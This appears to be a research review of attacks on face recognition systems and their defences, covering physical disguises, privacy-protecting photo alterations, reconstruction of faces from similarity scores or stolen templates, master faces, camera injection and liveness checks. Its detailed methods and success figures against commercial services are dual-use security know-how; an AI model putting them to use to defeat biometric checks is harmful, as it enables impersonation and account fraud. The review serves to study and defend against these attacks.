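Unlocking a phone uses verification, a one-to-one comparison. Finding a name for an unknown face uses identification, a one-to-many search in which the system compares the face with every template in a gallery and returns the closest one or several. Identification needs a stricter threshold because a false match rate (FMR) of 1% would produce about 100 false matches in a gallery of 10,000 strangers.

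### Dodging and impersonation

Let $x$ be a picture of the attacker, $\delta$ the alteration, $r$ the attacker's own stored photo and $v$ a stored photo of the victim. The attacker tries to solve one of two problems:

$$\text{dodging: }\min_{\delta}\, s(x+\delta,r)\qquad\qquad\text{impersonation: }\max_{\delta}\, s(x+\delta,v)$$

Dodging succeeds when the similarity falls below $\tau$, and impersonation succeeds when it rises above $\tau$. In a search, the dodger must keep their own entry off the list of candidates, and the impersonator must get the victim's entry to the top.

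Whether dodging or impersonation is harder depends largely on the match threshold. Suppose the attacker's unaltered face scores 0.70 against their own stored photo and 0.05 against the victim's. With a threshold of 0.30, a dodger has to lower the first score by 0.40, and an impersonator has to raise the second by 0.25. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.50, the dodger needs a fall of 0.20 and the impersonator a rise of 0.45. The two distances always add up to 0.65, so moving the threshold makes one attack harder and the other easier. Equal distances do not necessarily take equal effort, because a dodger can move away from their own template in many directions, while an impersonator has to move towards one particular victim's.

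In *Adversarial Camouflage*, several volunteers could not unlock their phones with Apple's Face ID while wearing face paint that barely affected many research models. A strict threshold may explain the difference.

A badly chosen threshold can also distort research results. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined thirteen published methods of altering faces in photos and found that ten used the same four thresholds. These values first appeared in 2021, and none of the papers explains where they came from. The thresholds give an FMR of about 1% on aligned faces but 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photographs, which were used to test several of the methods. A threshold that is too low makes impersonation look easier and dodging look harder than it is. Correcting the threshold more than halved two published impersonation results.

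The Flux-Guard results show signs of the same problem. The thresholds were supposed to let through 1% of photos, but about 10% of the unaltered photos in one dataset passed as the target person, and 23.1% did on one of the four models. With only four targets, chance resemblance could explain part of the excess.

### What attackers alter

An attacker who can supply a photo file, for example by uploading it, can change its pixels directly. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) puts a patch where the picture's texture hides changes, and alters each pixel's brightness without changing its basic colour. When 28 people with a background in machine learning viewed pairs of clean and altered pictures, they picked out the altered one only 4.2% of the time. Flux-Guard hides the attack inside a visible edit that the user asks for, such as added lipstick or glasses.

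Someone standing in front of a camera has to alter their appearance instead. In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues showed that eyeglass frames printed with an optimised pattern could work for both dodging and impersonation. *Face De-Identification* (2026) traces later worn attacks, including stickers, face masks and medical bandages, back to these frames. These attacks need little more than a printer. Attackers optimise the pattern over simulated conditions, as with the printed turtle, and penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

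Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, made a grey forehead patch without using gradients. Their software adds random blobs to the patch, keeps the one that most reduces the similarity score from a surrogate model, and repeats this for thousands of queries. The same patch is meant to work for any wearer. *From Pixels to Reality* replaces the printed patch with a pattern on a phone screen, which the user holds near their mouth.

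Make-up and paint cover more of the face but allow less detail. *Adversarial Camouflage* optimises only the width, angle and colours of stripes or chevrons, so that a person can paint the pattern in five to ten minutes.

Depth and infrared cameras can detect a flat patch, so Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, 3D-printed part of a face and pasted it onto the attacker. Optimising thousands of surface points separately tends to overfit to the surrogate model, so they adjusted 224 coefficients of a standard 3D face model: 80 for face shape, 64 for expression and 80 for skin texture. This keeps every candidate looking like a human face, which helps the attack transfer to other models. They ran 50 physical tests, compared with 3 to 30 in each of seven earlier studies, and report unlocking two phones and deceiving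 two access control systems. The attack requires a 3D printer and a good fit to the wearer's face.

Attackers can also alter the light that reaches the camera. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, used a nineteenth-century stage trick in which a sheet of glass in front of a person reflects the image of someone else. If the glass reflects a share $R$ of the light, the camera records

$$I_{\text{captured}}=(1-R)\,I_{\text{attacker}}+R\,I_{\text{target}}$$

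With ordinary glass, $R$ was about 9%, so the screen showing the target's face must be about ten times as bright as the attacker's face for both to contribute equal light. This attack needs no surrogate or optimisation, but the glass, the screen and the person must be in the right places.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

| Study | Alteration and goal | Test | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
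| Kaznacheev and colleagues | Printed forehead patch, dodging | Physical: 10 people, indoors and outdoors | ArcFace (surrogate) and FaceNet | Misidentified in 63–72% of frames on ArcFace, 92–99% on FaceNet |
| *From Pixels to Reality* | Patch on a phone screen, dodging | Physical: 5 people | One commercial camera, black-box | 56% of attempts succeeded |
| *Adversarial Camouflage* | Face paint, dodging | Physical: 20 people, 1,120 photos, even lighting | Ten research models | Average accuracy fell from 99.5% to 80.2% |
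| Fitzsimmons and Czajka | Reflected face, impersonation | Physical optics, but photos on a laptop in place of people: 100 identities | Five research models, FMR 1% | 0–7.3% of frames matched the target |
| Dutta and Zhang | Patch that is hard to see, impersonation | Digital, white-box | Four face classifiers | 94.5–99.4% succeeded |
| Flux-Guard, Wang and colleagues | Edited photo, impersonation | Digital; surrogates exclude the target model | Four research models | 86.5% in verification, 58.5% in search |

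Dutta and Zhang had an easier task than most real attackers because they had full knowledge of each model. They also attacked classifiers that choose from a fixed list of people, rather than systems that compare templates. In the Flux-Guard search, the altered photo had to be closer to the target than to anyone else in the gallery, including the person actually pictured. This requirement cut the average success rate from 86.5% to 58.5%, and to 26.3% on FaceNet, an older recognition model.

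The forehead patch has the strongest physical results, although the volunteers walked towards the camera and turned their heads by no more than 15 degrees. Kaznacheev and colleagues also tested unoptimised patches digitally. A grey rectangle fooled ArcFace, a widely used recognition model, in 2.3% of cases, and a strip of another person's forehead did so in 5.7%. The optimised patch fooled it in 80.7% of cases on the same photos, so the pattern matters. On FaceNet, the strip of forehead succeeded in 68.2% of cases, which suggests that much of the effect there comes from covering the forehead with someone else's skin.

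The phone screen test was small, with 125 attempts per method, but it involved a real product. Three older patches shown on the same screen succeeded in only 24% to 28% of attempts, and a blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition. The designers' smoothed version succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 48% for the unsmoothed one, although they had expected a screen to make smooth patterns unnecessary.

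Simulation greatly overstated the effect of face paint. Average recognition accuracy fell to 26.2% when an image generator added the best pattern to photographs, but was 80.2% when people wore the same pattern. For one large network, accuracy was 11.7% in simulation and 95.0% on real faces. Optimisation did help, since an unoptimised pattern left accuracy at 94.9% on real faces. However, most models still recognised most people wearing the optimised pattern.

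The reflection attack caused misidentification more than targeted impersonation. At a false match rate of 1%, ArcFace accepted 13.67% of the frames as the wrong person. Almost all of these frames matched a third person who appeared in neither image, and none matched the reflected face. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that using living people would not change their main conclusions, but they did not test this.

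### Why an attack fails on another system

Two models can recognise the same people equally well but arrange their templates differently, so a change that moves a face far from its owner in one model may do much less in another. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) reports results for earlier protective masks, which are patterns of small pixel changes that a user adds to photos. One mask made with ArcFace kept the owner from being the top match in 68.5% of searches on an ArcFace model, but in only 43.3% on a model called IR50. Across six models, it kept the owner from being the top match in 58.0% of searches and out of the top five in 47.0%.

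An attack can fail even when the attacker knows the recognition model, if the system prepares the image differently from the attacker. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) kept the same ArcFace model and changed the face detector. They used seven detectors, three attacks and 3,000 photos of 300 people. When the attack and the system used the same detector, nearly every attempt to dodge recognition succeeded. When they used different detectors, the success rate fell by as much as 78 percentage points, to 22%. Changing the method of shrinking the image mostly made little difference.

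Different face detectors crop the same face differently, so the altered pixels end up in different places. The alteration can even shift the box drawn by the detector it was designed for. Croft and colleagues found that the boxes before and after the alteration overlapped by 93% to 94%. For one attack, that small shift raised the similarity between the altered face and its original from −0.58 to −0.30, which undid part of the attack's effect.

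Croft and colleagues used photos that were already aligned and did not study the alignment step. Parlayıcı and colleagues studied it and say that it removes much of the difference between detectors. But alignment creates another problem for attackers, because most attack methods published since 2022 were tested on whole photographs or simple crops, while deployed systems usually align the face first. When Parlayıcı and colleagues put the same altered photos through detection, alignment and cropping, the dodging success of a standard transfer attack fell from 54.8% to 24.3%. The success of their own earlier attack, which spreads its changes differently, fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. On three newer models that neither attack had used as a surrogate, the standard attack lost 90% to 98% of its measured success.

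Most of the loss comes from resizing. Suppose an attack changes a row of pixels in the repeating pattern +2, +2, −2, −2, and the system halves the image by averaging neighbouring pairs. The result is +2, −2, so the pattern remains. If alignment first shifts the image by one pixel, each pair contains +2 and −2, and the pattern disappears. A broader pattern of four +2s and four −2s becomes +2, 0, −2, 0 after the same shift, so half of it remains. Parlayıcı and colleagues found similar sensitivity in real attacks. When they shifted the sampling grid by half an output pixel, the standard attack lost up to 55.5 percentage points, while their own lost at most 3.5.

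Attackers can prepare for a system's preprocessing even when they don't know exactly what it does. Croft and colleagues optimised each alteration over nine random crops and resizings, which raised one attack's success against an unfamiliar detector from 66% to 90%. Parlayıcı and colleagues included alignment in the gradient calculation and gained 24 to 58 percentage points on unfamiliar models and a commercial system. The privacy tool LowKey had done this in 2021, but later methods dropped it. Unknown preprocessing is therefore only a weak defence, especially when it follows the usual alignment procedure.

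### Altering photos to protect privacy

Many of these methods are meant for people who do not want companies or governments to track them. Dodging is more useful to them than impersonation, because a photo altered to match a stranger may still match its owner. At a threshold of 0.30, for example, a photo that scores 0.35 against the stranger and 0.45 against its owner matches both, so the owner can still be identified. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) also argues for dodging.

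*Fawkes* (2020) describes a tool that makes small changes to photos before the user posts them. A tracking company that collects the photos then associates the user's name with the wrong features. When it receives an unaltered picture of the user, for example from a security camera, it should identify the user as someone else. This is a poisoning attack on the tracker's data. People downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times.

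Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, object that the user has to act first. Once a company has copied a photo, the user cannot change the alteration, but the company can change its model at any time. The photo must therefore fool every future model for as long as the person's face stays recognisable. They tested Fawkes and LowKey on photos of 530 celebrities, with 20 of them in turn as the protected user. Against an ordinary model, the tools raised the error rate for that user from 8% to between 55% and 77%. They then tried two countermeasures:

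- **Waiting.** The original Fawkes, from July 2020, worked only against the model for which its designers had made it. An update in April 2021 worked against several others but failed against MagFace, a model from March 2021. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces.
- **Training on the tool's output.** A tracker can run a public tool on other people's photos and teach its model to give the clean and altered versions similar templates. The error rate for protected users then fell to that of the average user. A separate detector found altered photos with 99.8% precision and recall.

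Updating Fawkes does not protect photos already altered with the older version. A model that the new version could otherwise fool completely had an error rate of only 6% when half of a user's pictures carried the original alteration and half the new one. A single unaltered photo online also weakened the protection considerably, and most people already have unaltered photos online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that protecting privacy requires laws restricting face recognition.

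Newer methods mostly improve how well alterations work across different face recognition models. *Protego* (2025) builds a reusable pattern from the 3D shape of the user's face, so the alteration adjusts to their pose. It reports at least twice the protection of earlier methods and strong results on models not used to make the pattern. It is also designed for a case that earlier methods neglected, in which a tracker searches with an already altered photo. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Flux-Guard photos fooled face recognition more often than those from competing methods after compression, blurring and purification with an image generator.

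These results make it less likely that an ordinary model update will undo the protection. The objection about who acts first still stands, because a tracker can collect the photos, wait for a better model or train on the output of any public tool.

The objection applies less to glasses, patches and paint. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that when someone alters their appearance in front of a camera, the operator has already chosen a model and the wearer can adapt to it. But this advantage may be temporary, because an operator that keeps the recording can search it again with a newer model.

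## Can someone impersonate a stranger using only a system's answers?

The impersonation attacks in the previous section mostly start from a photo of the victim. An attacker without one can still submit faces to the system and read its answers. If the system returns a similarity score for each face, about 100 scores can be enough to construct an image that it accepts as the victim. If it returns only "accept" or "reject", a few dozen attempts give the attacker a small advantage over guessing.

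### How scores locate a template

Most current face recognition models scale every template to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two faces is the inner product of their templates. Let $y$ be the victim's stored template and $x_i$ the template of the $i$-th face the attacker submits. The score $x_i\cdot y$ measures how far $y$ extends in the direction of $x_i$.

Suppose a template had only three numbers and the victim's were $(0.60, 0.64, 0.48)$. An attacker who submits faces with the templates $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ gets scores of 0.60 and 0.64, the victim's first two numbers. The attacker sets the unknown third number to zero and rescales the result to length 1. This guess has a similarity of 0.88 to the true template, which equals the length of $(0.60, 0.64, 0)$, the projection of the victim's template onto the two directions tried. The similarity equals the projection's length in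 any number of dimensions if the directions are at right angles and the scores are exact.

Real templates often have 512 numbers. If the rows of a matrix $A$ are the templates of 100 submitted faces and $s$ is the list of their scores, then

$$s=Ay+\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ stands for the errors in the scores. A hundred equations cannot determine 512 unknowns, so the attacker takes the shortest vector that fits the scores best, $\hat y=A^{+}s$, where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$. An inverse model, a neural network that turns templates into pictures, then produces a face from $\hat y$.

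The attacker does not know the templates that the target system computes for the submitted faces, so *Scores Tell Everything about Bob* (Kim, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses templates from a surrogate model instead. This works because well-trained models produce much the same similarity score for any two faces, even though their templates differ. The attack also uses faces whose templates are nearly at right angles to each other, which limits how much errors in the scores distort the solution.

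Earlier attacks adjusted each new face according to the previous answer and needed far more queries. *Darker than Black-Box* (2021) describes the first reconstruction of recognisable faces from similarity scores alone, which took about 50,000 queries. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) describes a later method that took about 20,000. The newer attack uses the same 100 faces, fixed in advance, for every victim.

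### Three sources of error

The 2024 attack worked at moderate thresholds but almost never at strict ones. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, traced the failure to three errors. If $z$ is the template of the finished picture, then

$$\|y-z\|\le\underbrace{\|y-A^{+}(s-\varepsilon)\|}_{\text{projection}}+\underbrace{\|A^{+}\varepsilon\|}_{\text{scores}}+\underbrace{\|\hat y-z\|}_{\text{inversion}}$$

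The projection error is the part of the victim's template that lies outside the 100 directions. The score error arises because the surrogate and the target score the similarity of faces somewhat differently. Commercial services increase this error because they return a confidence value, which the attacker has to convert into a cosine similarity with an estimated formula. The inversion error arises because the picture's template does not exactly match the one the attacker asked for.

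The projection error alone can make an attack that uses random directions fail. The squared components of $y$ along 512 perpendicular directions add up to 1, so each averages 1/512. A hundred random directions therefore capture about 100/512, or 0.195, of the squared length, and the projection has a typical length of $\sqrt{0.195}\approx 0.44$. In the four open-source models that Kim and colleagues used, this is well above the 0.19 to 0.26 thresholds for a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000, but below the 0.52 to 0.55 thresholds for an FMR of one in a million. With no other errors, an attacker would need about 150 random directions to reach 0.54.

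Better-chosen directions capture more of a template than random ones because the templates of real faces are not spread evenly. Principal component analysis finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a large collection of templates. Kim and colleagues applied it to a public training set and turned the top 100 directions into faces to submit. They tested the result on LFW, a public collection of 13,233 photos of 5,749 people. The projections had an average length of 0.64, or about 41% of the squared length, which is twice the share for random directions.

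With all three errors present, the 2024 attack produced faces with an average similarity of 0.33 to the target. Removing the score error raised this to 0.46, a perfect inverse model raised it to 0.53, and switching to the better directions raised it to 0.64. The share of faces above the one-in-a-million threshold rose from about 0.2% to more than 97%. However, a real attacker can only reduce the score and inversion errors, not remove them.

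### Results on Amazon Rekognition

Amazon Rekognition is a commercial service that compares two faces and returns a confidence value from 0 to 100. The default threshold is 80, and Amazon recommends at least 99 for law enforcement. Kim and colleagues enrolled LFW photos and attacked each with 100 score queries:

| Version of the attack | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
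| 2024 method, repeated on the current service | 21.1% | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| With better-chosen faces | 99.6% | 97.4% | 46.7% |
| With a correction for score errors as well | 99.7% | 98.2% | 56.1% |
| With a more accurate inverse model as well | 99.9% | 99.8% | 92.8% |

The correction requires the service to compare the 100 submitted faces with one another. This adds 4,950 comparisons to the 100 per victim, but the attacker makes them only once and none involves a victim. At thresholds of 80 and 90, about 60 queries per victim were nearly as effective as 100. At 99, the success rate stayed low until about 50 queries and then rose steeply.

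On three open-source systems, with thresholds set for an FMR of one in a million, the attack succeeded in 32.63% to 89.27% of cases. The lowest figure came from the system that differed from the surrogate in network design, training data and training loss. An attacker who chooses a poor surrogate for an unknown product may therefore succeed much less often than the Rekognition result suggests.

The one-in-a-million thresholds are uncertain. Kim and colleagues estimated them by repeatedly drawing 4,096 people from a dataset, which gives about 8.4 million pairs, so each estimate depends on the eight or so most similar pairs. The thresholds jump from 0.30–0.39 at one in 100,000 to 0.52–0.55 at one in a million. A few photos of the same person under two names could cause this jump. If so, the true thresholds are lower and the attack would succeed more often. At the one-in-100,000 thresholds,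 it succeeded in at least 99.6% of cases on two of the three systems.

These results show the limits of a strict threshold. Raising the threshold makes chance matches rarer, but the attacker's image is constructed to approximate one person's template. An FMR of one in a million therefore does not mean that one attacker in a million succeeds. Strict thresholds also reject genuine users. On a test set that pairs frontal photos with profile views, one of the open-source systems accepted 60% of genuine pairs at the one-in-a-million threshold but 93% of the reconstructed faces. The reconstruction is built to approximate the stored photo's template, while a real photo from another angle produces a somewhat different one.

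The attacker needs a surrogate model, an inverse model for it, a way to submit images and, most importantly, the images' scores against the victim's stored template. The attacker doesn't need a photo of the victim or knowledge of the target model's parameters. A phone or banking app normally shows only whether the check succeeded, which prevents ordinary users from carrying out this attack. However, Kim and colleagues point out that an insider, such as a developer of the app, may still see the raw scores.

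### Rebuilding a face from a stolen template

An attacker who steals a template doesn't need scores, and the only error comes from reconstructing the photo from the template. Many operators store templates instead of photos to protect their users' privacy, but *LBFTI* (2026) assumes that attackers can obtain templates through database leaks, insiders or intercepted transmissions. The attacker runs many photos through the recognition system, collects their templates, and trains a network to reproduce each photo from its template. *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) is an early demonstration against FaceNet.

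Replacing the recognition model after a leak may not help. *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (2024) reports that faces rebuilt from one system's templates can also be used to get into other systems, and that more accurate recognition models were more vulnerable to reconstruction. A leak from one company could therefore let attackers impersonate its customers elsewhere.

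Until recently, an inverse model worked well only on templates from the recognition model it was trained for, and a thief may not know which model produced a leaked database. In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) sorted recognition models into five families by how their templates are distributed. They trained one network for each family and a classifier that weights each network's output. On templates from seven recognition models not used in training, they report an average improvement of 40% in the acceptance rate over earlier methods.

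### When the answer is only yes or no

An accept-or-reject answer contains much less information than a score. At an FMR of one in 10,000, a rejection rules out only about one ten-thousandth of the people the victim might be. An attacker with enough attempts can still succeed. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates* (2025) shows how to rebuild a template from these answers alone, and the resulting faces passed more than 98% of the time. Most services block an account or impose a delay long before an attacker can make that many attempts, so a realistic attacker has perhaps 5 to 30.

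With so few attempts, the attacker can try master faces, synthetic faces designed to match as many people as possible. Each template $z_i$ matches every template within a certain distance, so choosing master faces is a coverage problem, like placing a few phone masts to reach the most people. For $Q$ attempts, the attacker solves

$$\max_{z_1,\dots,z_Q}\;\Pr\left[z_i\cdot t>\tau\text{ for at least one }i\right]$$

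where $t$ is the template of a randomly chosen person and $\tau$ is the match threshold. Randomly chosen faces succeed with a probability of about $Q$ times the FMR. Master faces can do better only if people's templates crowd together in some regions.

In one 2021 study, master faces matched 17% to 22% of people at an FMR of one in 1,000. In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) tested published master faces on six newer models, where they matched only 0.01% to 0.31% of people at the same FMR. The match scores looked like those between ordinary strangers. Terhörst and colleagues concluded that master faces work only on the model they were optimised for. They also calculated that if a model separated people perfectly, even the best master face would match a negligible share of them, because as templates got longer, the number of people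 the model could tell apart would grow much faster than the number one face could match.

Real models do not separate people perfectly, and an attacker may be able to optimise against the same model the target uses. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, note that many apps rely on a commercial face recognition service and often disclose which one. The attacker can buy access to that service and request scores for pairs of their own images, without seeing a score for the victim.

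Those scores reveal how the templates are arranged. If the columns of $A$ are now the templates of the attacker's images, the table of pairwise scores is $A^{\top}A$. Any square matrix $L$ with $L^{\top}L=A^{\top}A$ equals $RA$, where $R$ is an unknown rotation or reflection. Because $R$ leaves all distances unchanged, the attacker can see where templates crowd together without knowing their values. Paik and colleagues grouped the templates of about 93,000 people into clusters and repeatedly picked the cluster centre that covered the most people not yet covered. They then turned the chosen centres into pictures with the 2024 score-based attack, using scores they could calculate themselves. They paid about $100 in Rekognition fees, a one-time cost.

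The following rates are the share of LFW faces that at least one of the attempts matched:

| System | FMR | Attempts | Random faces | Master faces | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace, open-source | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.008% | 0.076% | 9.5 times |
| ElasticFace, open-source | 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.325% | 1.685% | 5.2 times |
| Rekognition | 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.294% | 0.817% | 2.8 times |
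| Rekognition | 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 0.041% | 0.114% | 2.8 times |

The 9.5-fold increase is the largest that Paik and colleagues found, and it is based on very few matches. LFW has 13,233 photos, so 0.076% is at most about ten of them. On a second dataset, the increase in the same setting was fourfold.

The success rate against any single victim stays low. Thirty attempts with random faces at an FMR of one in 10,000 succeed about 0.3% of the time, and master faces raise this to 0.8% on Rekognition. The difference matters more to someone who attacks many accounts. Across 10,000 accounts with 30 attempts each, random faces would open about 29 and master faces about 82. It also matters for a door that opens to anyone on a list. If 100 people are enrolled and their templates are independent, master faces raise the chance that 30 attempts match at least one of them from about 25% to 56%.

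A strict threshold protects against this attack. On Rekognition, Paik and colleagues found that a false match rate of one in 10,000 corresponds to a confidence value of about 45, and one in 100,000 to about 69. Both values are below the default threshold of 80, so their results probably overstate the risk to an app that uses the default.

### Would the images pass a live camera check?

Both Rekognition attacks used image files sent directly to the service. An attacker facing a phone camera would have to show the picture on paper, a screen or a mask, or feed the file into the app in place of the camera image. Many systems also run presentation attack detection, which looks for signs that the camera is filming a fake instead of a live face. Kim and colleagues plausibly argue that their attack exploits a separate step and could be combined with existing methods of fooling cameras, but they did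 not test this.

The generated pictures are only 128 by 128 pixels and look little like the victims, so a person comparing them with a photo would probably notice the difference. With an inverse model that produces sharper pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, the success rate at threshold 99 was 53.9%. Printing the pictures could lower their similarity scores further, which matters most when the scores are barely above the threshold.

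Some evidence suggests that reconstructed faces can still fool a system after being printed. In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021), master faces were printed on paper or shown on a laptop, then photographed again. They still matched strangers more often than the ordinary false match rate in 19 of 24 cases. The test used older models, thresholds at which about 10% of strangers matched, and no check for a live person.

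A live check can also correctly confirm that a real person is present and still miss the fraud. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) used their own selfies to make profile pictures of people who looked different, for example of another gender, but whose templates still matched. They uploaded the pictures to a popular dating app, and a real person then sat for its live face check. The app gave the fake profiles verification badges.

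## How well do defences for face recognition hold up?

A face recognition service can stop an attack when it receives the picture from the camera, when it checks for a live person, when the model computes a template, or when it decides how much information to return to the sender. Most of these defences turn away some genuine users, and few published tests include an attacker who has studied the defence.

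### Checks on the camera feed

An attacker who can't fool a camera may be able to bypass it. In an injection attack, the attacker sends the recognition software a stored photo, a recorded video or a deepfake in place of the camera's picture. Many attackers use a virtual camera, a program that a web browser treats as a real camera.

Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, built a detector that tests how the camera responds to changes in settings, without using the picture. The web app requests various frame heights and frame rates, including odd ones such as a height of 11 pixels. It records the settings the camera reports, those it delivers and how long each change takes. A physical camera has to reconfigure its hardware, while a virtual one only changes a software setting. In one pair of sessions, the physical camera took more than 50 times as long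 as the virtual one for four of the six heights requested.

No single sign of a virtual camera is reliable across all browsers and devices, so researchers trained a model on data from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. With the threshold set to miss 10% of virtual cameras, the model rejected 14.6% of genuine users. It rejected 68.3% when set to miss 1%, and 91.7% when set to miss 0.1%. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, the 10% setting would stop 90 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 sessions and turn away about 14,600 genuine users. A larger training set improved the results noticeably.

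Kurmankhojayev and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who imitates a real camera's replies. They accept that such an attack is possible but think it probably wouldn't be worth the effort. That may be true for a lone fraudster, but a criminal group could write the software once and use it many times.

A stronger approach is for the camera to sign each picture cryptographically. According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, experts consider this technically possible but do not expect it to become mandatory soon, because many consumer cameras lack such protection. ISO/IEC's draft international standard *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025) acknowledges that without it, an app cannot be sure its data came from a real camera.

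The draft also describes random challenges. The app may ask the user to turn their head or read out a word, or it may change the camera's focus and check that the picture blurs accordingly. Five movements can come in 120 different orders, so preparing a video for each is impractical. Random challenges work well against recordings but less well against live face swapping, where the attacker performs the movements and software replaces their face. However, live swaps usually contain visible flaws, according to the draft.

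### Liveness detection

Presentation attack detection, also called liveness detection, looks for signs that the camera is filming a photo, a screen or a mask. *Robust Face Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication using Single Image* (Raha and Chae, 2025) describes a small neural network that examines the face together with some of the background, where the edge of a sheet of paper or a screen may show. The average of its error rates for missed attacks and rejected genuine images was 2.7%. The test set contained only ten people, all filmed indoors in normal light with the same type of tablet.

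Detectors often do much worse on unfamiliar data. Raha and Chae cite an earlier detector that looks for a pulse in changes in skin colour. Its average error was about 28% when its designers trained it on one dataset and tested it on another.

Commercial products have a similar problem with genuine users. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine products on pictures of 634 volunteers, taken with three phone models. The vendors had set their products to reject 1% of genuine users.

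| Conditions | Average share rejected | Median | Products below 3% on all three phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff guiding the user | 4% | 0% | 7 of 9 |
| Office-level light, automatic capture | 8% | 2% | 4 of 9 |
| Low light, staff guiding the user | 14% | 4% | 1 of 9 |

The averages are well above the medians because a few products did very badly. One rejected nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of the volunteers on an iPhone and 4% on a Samsung phone. An operator could reduce these rejections by loosening the threshold, but would then let more fakes through. Howard and colleagues measured only how the products performed on genuine users, so their results do not show how many fakes each product would catch.

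Neither study used optimised attacks. A liveness detector is itself a neural network, so an attacker can search for inputs that fool it. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues cite white-box and black-box attacks of this kind on software that detects deepfakes in images. Liveness detection is also poorly suited to some of the attacks described earlier, because someone wearing face paint or a forehead patch is alive, and an injected video need not show paper or screen edges.

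Running several checks in a row helps only if they miss different attacks, and their false rejections add up. If a camera check rejects 14.6% of genuine users and an independent liveness check rejects 4%, together they reject about 18%.

### Detecting or removing adversarial patterns

The next layer of defence deals with deliberate alterations to the picture. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* describes two approaches. One trains a classifier to tell altered faces from genuine ones, and the other transforms every picture before recognition to try to destroy any alteration.

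Detectors and face alignment both have a poor record once attackers adapt. Carlini and Wagner evaded every general-purpose detector they examined. Face alignment makes attacks less successful, but attackers who account for it recover much of that loss. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built a near-perfect detector of altered photos, but it was never tested against anyone trying to evade it.

People wear glasses, make-up and plasters for ordinary reasons, so a detector that treats them as suspicious will reject genuine users. Defences that work by removing an added pattern have nothing to remove from the faces that Kim and colleagues reconstructed from similarity scores, because a neural network generated the whole picture.

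### Hardened recognition models

Adversarial training has lasted better than other defences in ordinary image classification, where the model chooses from a fixed list of classes and training can attack every one of them. A face recognition model has to work on people who were not in its training data. It learns by sorting photos of the training identities, but in use it only compares templates. To resist impersonation, a picture $x$ must satisfy

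$$\max_{\delta\in S}\, s(x+\delta,v)\le\tau\quad\text{for every other person } v \text{ who may ever enrol}$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted alterations, $s$ the similarity of two templates and $\tau$ the match threshold. Training can check this only for the people in the training set, and the operator usually chooses $\tau$ afterwards.

Relying on distances causes another problem. The easiest way to stop small alterations from moving a template far is to make the template less sensitive to the picture in general. But this also brings the templates of different people closer together, so the operator has to use a stricter threshold to tell strangers apart.

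*RobFR* (2020) benchmarks adversarial robustness in face recognition and supplies adversarially trained models. In a 2025 paper on generating adversarial faces, Kim and colleagues credit it with showing that adversarial training helps against small pixel changes. They attacked four of its models and a newer model with a certified defence against such changes. They set each model's match threshold to give a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. One version of their attack used 100 similarity scores from the target, and the other used none, relying on transfer from a surrogate model.

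| Model | Threshold | Genuine pairs accepted | Success with 100 scores | Success without scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, ArcFace loss | 0.590 | 38.9% | 0% | 0.5–4.0% |
| Standard adversarial training, CosFace loss | 0.484 | 28.5% | 0% | 0.2–1.2% |
| TRADES, ArcFace loss | 0.918 | 12.8% | 0% | 0.9–12.2% |
| TRADES, CosFace loss | 0.768 | 51.9% | 0% | 0.4–2.2% |
| Certified defence | 0.231 | 84.0% | 75.7–91.2% | 11.6–39.3% |

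The ranges cover five versions of the attack, each of which generated faces of a different gender or ethnic group.

The adversarially trained models resisted the attack but were barely usable, since they rejected 48% to 87% of genuine pairs. The strictest one matched two templates only if they lay within about 23 degrees of each other, compared with 77 degrees for the certified model. Adversarial training may not explain all of these rejections, because the certified model also had a different network design and different training data. With thresholds chosen for the best overall accuracy, the four models accepted 60% to 88% of genuine pairs. But they also accepted 7% to 17% of pairs of strangers, and the attack without scores succeeded in 4% to 83% of cases.

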